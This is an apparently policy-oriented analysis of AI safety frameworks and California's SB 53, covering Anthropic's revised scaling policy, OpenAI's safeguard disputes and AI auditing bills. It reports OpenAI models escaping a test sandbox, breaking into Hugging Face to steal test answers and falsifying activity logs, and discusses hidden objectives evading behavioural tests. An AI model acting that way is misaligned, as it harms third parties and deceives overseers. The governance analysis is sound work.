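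Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the pause promise because an exception had already made it conditional. Mowshowitz makes the good point that this exception applied when another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, but under the new policy Anthropic may be the first to pass it.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is worse. That would make honest corrections easier. But as Mowshowitz points out, anger at broken promises was the old policy's enforcement mechanism. Outsiders have hardly any reason to rely on a voluntary promise that a company can revise without upsetting anyone. SB 53's requirement to publish a justification depends on somebody reading it sceptically.

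Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's decision as permission to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Karnofsky replies that no leading company was going to slow down significantly because of such a policy, so little is lost if they admit it. It is hard to say how much influence version 3.0 has had. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for rivals' actions in their frameworks, so they did not get the idea from Anthropic. But Anthropic may have made doing so more respectable, since it was the first company to publish a framework and had a reputation for caution.

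A more practical complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Williams and Freund call this grading its own homework. They suggest it could at least have made some easy, unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level. Karnofsky admits that the policy doesn't require the reports to be good. He is relying on outsiders to compare different companies' reports, which requires other companies to publish some.

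Anthropic has since let an outside organization, METR, examine a private version of the August Risk Report and a large amount of other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has a second opinion on Anthropic's self-assessment but cannot examine the reasons for it.

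### Was it easier to admit crossing the threshold?

If heavy consequences discourage a company from admitting that its models are dangerous, lighter ones should make the admission easier. Anthropic made such an admission on 10 November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company reported in a securities filing that day that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain.

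Under the old policy, such an announcement might have forced Anthropic to pause. Under version 3.4, the main consequences are the safety work in the Roadmap and an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. This is what Karnofsky's theory predicts, but other explanations are at least as good. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors about a known risk can face expensive lawsuits. METR had also published its doubts five days earlier. Zinner reports that METR used figures in Anthropic's private report to put the acceleration at 1.97 times. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Progress may also have become too fast to deny.

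Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. If fear of liability to investors prompted the disclosure, the law made a company more candid about danger, the opposite of what critics of SB 53 expect. But the company disclosed only a judgement in the filing and did not promise to do anything about it.

Anthropic has also slowed down twice since it dropped the promise to pause. It stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents that it reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November, it postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic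 hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

Mowshowitz had written that he would publicly admit to being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may not be long enough, and investors do not seem to have expected much of a loss, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the news. The two delays show that a company may slow down without having promised to, but the promise may still have been useful, because without it Anthropic chose when to stop and can choose when to resume.

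Karnofsky had argued that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors, since it could not prove that its models were dangerous. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that the company was treating political will as something it could not influence, even though its chief executive could help create it by calling for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he calls for laws that would require outside testing and limit how quickly AI systems can build their successors.

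### Did SB 53 cause the change?

Nothing in Karnofsky's account suggests that SB 53 prompted the rewrite. He began pushing for it in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the act. By the time version 3.0 appeared, the separate Frontier Compliance Framework already covered Anthropic's duties under the act. Anthropic cited ambiguous test results and safeguards that no company could manage alone. It also complained that governments had done too little, citing a political climate hostile to regulation.

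No legal reasons appear in the public explanations, but that is only weak evidence, because a company would be unlikely to announce that it had weakened a safety promise on its lawyers' advice. The dates and the separate document are stronger evidence.

The testimony is still relevant to SB 53, because the act leaves companies to decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold. If a framework promises expensive safeguards above a certain level, the company is legally required to provide them only once it finds that a model has reached that level. The duty to follow the framework therefore adds a legal reason to avoid a finding that Anthropic's staff already felt pressure to avoid.

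The act's ban on misleading statements creates the opposite incentive, since a company that hides a clear test result risks a penalty. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. When the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's was, a company could probably defend either finding, and it would have good reason to choose the one that required less of it.

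## Alleged breaches and enforcement in the California law's first year

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 concerned OpenAI and came less than six weeks after the act took effect. Two larger cases that summer also concerned OpenAI. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued the company, but the two laws named at the top of his complaint are much older than SB 53.

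### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A High model can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company was not certain the model could do either, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests.

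In a table of the consequences of a High rating, one column of the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means extensive use inside the company. Misalignment here means a model working against its developer, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, only in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. A High model that also had this ability might get around the company's monitoring.

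In the system card, OpenAI turned that description of the risk into a condition for requiring the safeguards. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the group also argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Calvin was not neutral, since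 the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode among the bill's sponsors. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, had confirmed the finding on autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that cannot work alone for long has little chance of sabotaging anything. But the sentence about safeguards does not make autonomy a condition. Another passage in the framework also weakens OpenAI's case by listing a model's "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims the company can make to show that its safeguards are sufficient. That claim naturally belonged in a written safeguards report, which would also have had to assess the remaining risk, but OpenAI used it as a reason why the requirement did not apply.

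The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for it and relied on substitutes. One outside result supports the company: the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a suite run by the security firm Irregular. But OpenAI itself mentioned "improved long-horizon autonomy" when describing its cyber tests, and a US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI also assumed the model lacked autonomy because it had too little evidence of it, even though it had assumed High cyber capability because it could not rule that out.

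The two sides largely agreed on what OpenAI had done. The company was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. The case therefore depended on whether the framework required more than this monitoring. The critics have the better reading of the text, though a court might hesitate to penalise a company for following an interpretation that it disclosed on the day of release.

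SB 53 gave OpenAI 30 days to publish a revised framework and justify the change if the note in the system card altered the promise, but required neither if the note only explained what the promise had always meant. A company can therefore avoid the duty to justify a change if it can describe the change as a clarification.

OpenAI said it would clarify its meaning in a future version, but it does not appear to have published one. In May, it designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. That document is vaguer, so the February accusation would be much harder to make under it. The complaint may not have prompted the document, which also addresses European rules.

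The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later Bonta was still building his office's AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). There is no public sign that the office has opened or closed a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers.

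Critics asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

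Calvin thought the unreleased model involved in the attack looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought so too on a plain reading, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. But he noted that it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited covered "all severity levels", and that a strict reader might want to see more serious ones.

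That phrase belongs only to the first route. The second route fits the incident better, since OpenAI had not told the models to attack Hugging Face and they worked out how to do it themselves. OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was novel or the target well defended.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and instead referred to a review it was conducting with outside advisers. On 7 August, it said it had rated its previous models as High, not Critical. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack. OpenAI did not explain why the attack fell short of the definition.

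The intrusion also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High too, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so the company could hardly argue again that they lacked autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment". In August, the company said it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every other run in which a model could use tools. If the framework's safeguards applied only to deployments, OpenAI could have followed its text and still missed the attack.

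In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law. By July, after OpenAI had designated the other document, she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. The designated document has no halting rule, so even a clear finding that a model was Critical might not have established a breach of SB 53.

SB 53 also did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. The act gives developers 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the office said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this is because reportable incidents generally have to kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because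 the act excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

The first reason is fairly well supported. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident before the final vote to those that "actually result in harm", so a loss of control that injured nobody no longer counted.

The second is less certain. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that METR later found the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This deception was arguably reportable, but only if it also revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

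The state ruled only on the duty to report, not on whether OpenAI had followed its framework. An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, did not settle that question either. OpenAI gave the two groups access to only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed at its request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

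### Astra and the partial pause

On 7 August, a few weeks after the intrusion, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which had played no part in the attack. This time the company made the finding itself, and it had done so the night before the announcement, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The same halting rule was at issue with Astra, but OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, some of Astra's training and evaluations were running, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

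Whether this kept the promise depends on the word "specified". Read literally, the framework lets OpenAI resume once it has written down an adequate standard, even if it has not yet met that standard everywhere. OpenAI arguably did more than this required, because it allowed only work that met the new controls. But it listed those controls in its announcement without stating that they met a Critical standard, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met the condition for resuming. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, though it did not promise to. It announced the rewrite only when Astra might already have become Critical.

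On 18 August, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding, but it had already paused some work before it made any finding about Astra. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused access to a different internal model after seeing new kinds of failure. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. These earlier pauses suggest that visible failures were enough to make it stop some work.

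The framework explains a narrower set of measures. After finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to the model and began monitoring all use of it with tools, not just its training and evaluations. OpenAI said it took both steps because of the finding. This is fairly good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, though OpenAI had just seen what a less capable model could do and might have taken the same precautions without a threshold.

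The effect of outside pressure is harder to assess. On 4 August, three days before the announcement, a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was secure. They also demanded that it stop the testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI attributed its decision to expert assessments and test results from the previous few days, and did not mention the letter.

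The omission proves little, because a company has reason to credit its own policy instead of its critics. The framework explanation fits OpenAI's measures better, since they applied specifically to Astra, while the demand concerned the testing behind the hack. Pressure may have had more influence on how openly OpenAI announced the finding. The company could have applied the same controls without telling anyone, and it was already facing public questions about whether it would ever call a model Critical.

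The pause was costly in any case. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By then, the company was asking California for a stronger law. SB 53's duty to follow a framework probably did not cause the pause, since the rule requiring a halt is in the voluntary document.

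### What the Attorney General has done

| Date (2026) | Action by California's Attorney General | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January | Cease-and-desist letter to xAI | Sexualised images made by its chatbot |
| February | Declines to confirm or deny an investigation | Alleged breach of SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex |
| September | Formal investigation of OpenAI | Hugging Face intrusion |
| End of September | Subpoena to OpenAI | Incidents involving its models |
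| Mid-November | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents |

Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* dates the formal investigation to September. When the California Attorney General's office announced the subpoena, it said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

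The lawsuit's accusations resemble a case under SB 53. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control. SB 53 prohibits both when they concern a company's designated framework or catastrophic risk. But the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. The unfair competition law covers unlawful as well as deceptive business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case.

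The older laws give the state at least two advantages. First, they allow court orders as well as penalties, while SB 53 allows only fines. The complaint's title indicates that Bonta is seeking both, and a court order could require OpenAI to change how it tests models. Second, it matters less which document OpenAI calls its framework, because a false assurance can deceive the public wherever the company publishes it, much as a broken privacy policy can count as deception under federal law. A company that keeps its firmest promises in a voluntary document may therefore get less legal protection than it expects.

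The suit also shows what the state can learn by demanding information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Neither the framework nor SB 53's reporting system had revealed that figure. Bonta still accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes him describing OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

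Like California, Alabama used general laws. It has no law requiring safety frameworks, but in August it opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws. A state evidently does not need a publication requirement to act, although published safety claims may make a deception case easier to prove.

Bonta sued about four months after the intrusion, which is fairly quick for a complicated case. The February complaint has produced no public result in almost ten months. The intrusion had an identifiable victim and received national attention, whereas the February complaint was about one sentence in a policy document. The letter to xAI also followed quickly on visible harm. Three episodes are too few to infer a general policy, especially as the office may be investigating the February complaint in secret. But so far, companies that break a promise without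 hurting anyone have faced little public enforcement.

Official reports may not fill the gap. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of critical safety incidents in 2027, but CalMatters reports that it will not identify whose models were responsible. The summary will also omit incidents that developers did not have to report, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Precise accusations without proof

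The Midas Project could compare a particular entry in a table with the system card and identify the missing safeguard, which is the kind of scrutiny that supporters of publication hope for. But OpenAI had published frameworks and system cards for years before SB 53 required them, so critics could have made much the same comparison without it. The law turned a complaint about a broken promise into an allegation of illegal conduct, which probably made it more newsworthy and obliged OpenAI to defend its compliance.

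Vague wording gave OpenAI a defence in February and a plausible one in July. The disputed passages date from April 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so they aren't evidence that the act made the framework vaguer. They show how a company can benefit from imprecision that it may not have intended. A rival watching the February dispute could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's mistake was naming a specific safeguard at all. OpenAI's later document moved away from naming specific safeguards, but no framework is known to have changed because of a complaint.

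All three cases involve OpenAI and the danger of cyberattacks. OpenAI is unusually easy to accuse because its framework is more specific than most, and a company that promised only "appropriate measures" could behave worse without being accused of a breach. The lack of similar cases against other developers is therefore weak evidence that they comply. The cases also cannot show how often SB 53 prevented a breach, since a company that ran a promised test to avoid a violation would not make the news.

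OpenAI's files might settle even the February dispute. The framework commits the company to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Those records should show whether the group already understood the safeguards to depend on autonomy when it reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex, or whether OpenAI adopted that reading after realising that the safeguards were missing. The Attorney General could demand the records, but the public has no right to see them.

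## Minimum standards and independent audits

An auditor with access to OpenAI's files might have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex quickly by checking when the company's Safety Advisory Group decided that the missing safeguards depended on autonomy. But an auditor today would measure OpenAI against its Frontier Governance Framework, which is much vaguer about safeguards, and might find nothing to report.

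Minimum standards and audits address different weaknesses in a law that only requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Suppose a law also required large developers' models to refuse at least 90 percent of a standard set of dangerous questions. A company could promise only "appropriate filters" in its framework, or raise its own threshold the day before a release, but it would still have to meet the 90 percent minimum. Without an auditor, however, it could claim 90 percent after testing the filter on easy questions, or after no test at all. If the law required an audit but set no minimum, the public might learn that the filter blocks 40 percent and that the company never promised more.

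No American state law, in force or yet to take effect, combines minimum standards with independent audits. The European Union comes closest, with a loose duty to reduce risks and a regulator that can inspect models.

### New York's abandoned ban and Illinois's auditors

New York's legislature passed a minimum standard in 2025 and later removed it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the first version of the RAISE Act would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity and safeguards, and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Courts would have decided what "unreasonable" meant.

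In negligence cases, American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a filter costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion attack from 3 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, so under this test releasing the model without it would be unreasonable. If the filter cut the chance only from 1.5 percent to 1 percent, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm, and the company could defend leaving it out.

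Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities to within a percentage point, so the verdict might depend on which expert the judge believed. Governor Hochul reasonably objected that the obligations lacked specificity. But a loose standard doesn't go out of date the way a precise one does. A court in 2030 could consider what was reasonable at that time without waiting for the legislature to update a number.

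Under the amended act, each company sets the standard in its own framework, and the maximum penalties are a tenth of the original ones. If a company openly released a dangerous model without a filter, and had not committed to one in its framework, the Attorney General would have had a case under the first version of the act but probably would not under the amended version.

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 but sets no minimum standard for frameworks. The audits should expose skipped tests, but the auditor will have no basis for objecting to an unambitious framework, and a bad report will lead to a penalty only if the Attorney General sues. The company also chooses its auditor, the arrangement that produced unreliable reports in Gujarat.

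### California's AB 1

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited.

Nine days after SB 813 became law, Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend further changes. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists the options, including placing evaluators inside the companies' laboratories and requiring verification of companies' frameworks under standards that a verification organisation deems adequate. Under the second option, the verifier would also help decide the standard, and a developer free to choose its verifier could look for a lenient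 one.

AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, deals with that problem: it would have the state assign evaluators to work inside the large developers. The bill's official summary, Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), does not cover who would pay them. The source of their pay matters because payment from a central pool was part of the reform that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

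The bill also contains something like a minimum standard. Before using a frontier model internally or releasing it, a developer would have to assess its catastrophic risks and, according to Newsweek, "address" severe ones. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company that discovers a grave danger only has to do what its framework promises. The meaning of "address" could become as contentious as the meaning of "unreasonable" was in New York.

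The consequences of failure would be much heavier than under SB 53, which provides only for fines. California's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within an hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to report loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which may not have met SB 53's reporting threshold.

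AB 1 would also cover more companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the bill lowers the compute threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations. The heaviest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so these duties could apply to a well-funded start-up even if it had no revenue.

Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring the bill, and several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees have praised it publicly. Mowshowitz expects it to pass in similar form. But before sending SB 53 to the governor, legislators removed its audit requirement and cut most of its maximum fine, so a bill's first text is weak evidence of what will become law.

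### The federal bills and their effect on state laws

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and hire a licensed verification organisation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify these organisations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that audits would take place twice a year.

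Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defines. This suggests that its sponsors wanted to regulate how much protection a company provides, not just whether it keeps its commitments. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little.

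Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, but nobody has introduced the whole draft. The bill would require frameworks to meet minimum requirements and large developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). For the very largest developers, licensed verification organisations would also assess whether the frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Illinois auditors have no power to find a framework too weak. The last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to House committees, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January.

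Both federal texts would override some state laws. The June draft would suspend for three years any state laws specifically about AI model development. The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. That seems to cover SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's audits and much of AB 1, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether laws already in force would be displaced. States would keep their consumer protection laws, so California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on older statutes, might well survive.

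The FRONTIER Act would give California stronger rules than SB 53 in some respects, because it adds minimum requirements and a yearly audit. But it would be a poor replacement for AB 1 if developers could choose their own verifiers, as the word "retain" in the June draft implies.

| Law or bill | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | Legislature, with courts interpreting "unreasonable" | Attorney General | State | Penalties up to $10 million, then $30 million |
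| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Company | Attorney General | State | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's act | Company | Auditor the company hires | Company | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| AB 1 (introduced) | State | Evaluators the state assigns | Not in the official summary | Emergency orders, including suspension |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Federal government, with verifiers judging the largest developers' frameworks | Independent auditors and licensed verifiers | Probably the developer | Federal emergency orders if catastrophic risk is imminent |

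### The case for going further

Supporters of minimum standards mostly cite the frameworks' record. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the top three AI companies have all abandoned or sidestepped safety promises, and that no outside rule stopped them. It concludes that developers should advise on the rules but government must have the final say. ARI also wants a defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model, so that the decision doesn't depend on politics.

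ARI thinks an independent private market for audits does not exist yet, so it would have the government do the first audits itself. Approved private firms could take over later. This avoids the conflict of interest in Illinois's design, but the government would have to compete for scarce specialists with the companies it inspects.

In its earlier critique of SB 53, ARI suggested that agencies could base minimum safety measures on the best commitments companies had already made. SaferAI's scores showed that most companies could have promised much more by copying one another's best passages, so an agency could set minimums without inventing much. However, a commitment that looks good on paper may not work in practice.

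In a November 2026 Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53's approach of trusting companies to design their own risk management while government verifies their claims, for much the same reasons as Newsom's expert group gave in 2025. But they write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They argue that California needs more capacity for evaluating models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. They effectively concede that government verification is still underdeveloped. The Attorney General can investigate a suspected breach, but SB 53 does not assign anyone to look for breaches.

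OpenAI also asked for stronger rules in August 2026, after lobbying against SB 53 a year earlier. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. These would be minimum standards, because a company would have to monitor its models even if its framework never mentioned monitoring.

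The request came after the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI had already introduced much of this monitoring. A company that already does the monitoring loses little when the law requires it of everyone, and it gains if rivals were avoiding the expense. The request is therefore self-interested, but it also fits the treaty theory described earlier, in which binding everyone reduces what each participant gives up by being cautious.

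### Costs, immature standards and thresholds that date

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" protecting established companies, since newer ones would also need monitoring systems, specialists and review committees. OpenAI made the same argument to Newsom in 2025, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura accepted that the protections might still be necessary.

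The strength of this objection depends on the coverage threshold. SB 53's framework duty begins at $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not apply to struggling start-ups. The objection applies more plausibly to AB 1, whose spending threshold could cover a company with investors but few customers. Mowshowitz thinks the restrictions would put the leading laboratories at a disadvantage, because smaller developers would not face the same burdens.

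*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, published by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation after SB 53 passed, argues that a law should leave room for experiment and gather information about "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms", because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. When its three-month testing schedule turned out to make tests less thorough, the company could change the rule itself, whereas a legislature might take years to do the same.

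Some of the harms that were hypothetical when Reason made that argument have since happened. After the summer of 2026, a rule about isolating and monitoring hacking tests would address a demonstrated risk. Reason also warned that if the reports required by SB 53 became routine filings, legislators might turn to stricter measures. The law's start has not been promising, since the state's first summary of incidents isn't due until 2027 and it is unclear whether OpenAI even had to report the most alarming incident of 2026.

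Standards can become outdated. Reason cites a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train would need a tenth as many after about four and a half years, well below SB 53's threshold. Recent progress has been considerably faster. This is a good reason to let an agency update a threshold without a new statute. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by allowing officials to raise its coverage thresholds, but efficiency gains call for lowering compute thresholds.

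### What tests of behaviour cannot verify

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that observing a model's behaviour cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. This technical limit would apply even under a permanent standard with an honest auditor.

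Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective would fail the test half the time, and a harmless model would always pass, then a pass lowers the chance to about 5 percent. But if a model with a hidden objective could recognise the tests and behave well throughout, it would also always pass, and the chance would stay at 10 percent however many tests the auditor ran.

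Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural testing sufficient to show that a model has a particular ability or that its bias stays within limits. They do not consider it sufficient to rule out deception or a hidden objective, or to show that a model's most dangerous abilities stay below some bound. An auditor can therefore confirm that a model has crossed a capability threshold far more easily than that it has not.

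It therefore matters who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, so it assumed the model wasn't. A minimum standard could reverse that assumption and require safeguards unless the company could rule the ability out. But if companies can rarely rule out an ability, the safeguards would apply to almost every advanced model. That may be acceptable for monitoring, despite the expense, but much less so for a duty to stop development.

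Access to a model's internal workings would help auditors detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Outside auditors usually lack the access these probes require. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are too immature to close the gap alone. A probe that works in staged scenarios may also miss kinds of deception that those scenarios didn't include.

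They place SB 53 in their worst category, where the evidence for a safety claim would require access that outside verifiers don't have. This is a little unfair, since SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risk, not to prove that their models are safe. The criticism would apply more strongly to a law that required such proof. AB 1's embedded evaluators might come closer to having the necessary access than any current auditor, depending on what access the final bill gives them.

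An auditor could do much of their work without solving this problem. They could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the version it released, before the release date. They could also test a filter on questions the company had never seen, inspect the controls protecting model weights, and compare published summaries with the original logs. Even these checks are harder to do on general-purpose models than taking a pollution reading, and evaluators who work on behalf of the companies they assess have a conflict of interest, as Johnson (2026) points out in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

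In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was not monitoring the test run in which its models escaped. An auditor could have discovered this through an ordinary check of the company's records, without knowing anything about the models' hidden objectives. But because OpenAI had chosen to concentrate its monitoring on other activities, the auditor might have had no broken promise to report. A legal minimum for monitoring would have made the lapse a violation.

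### Would companies stop at the minimum?

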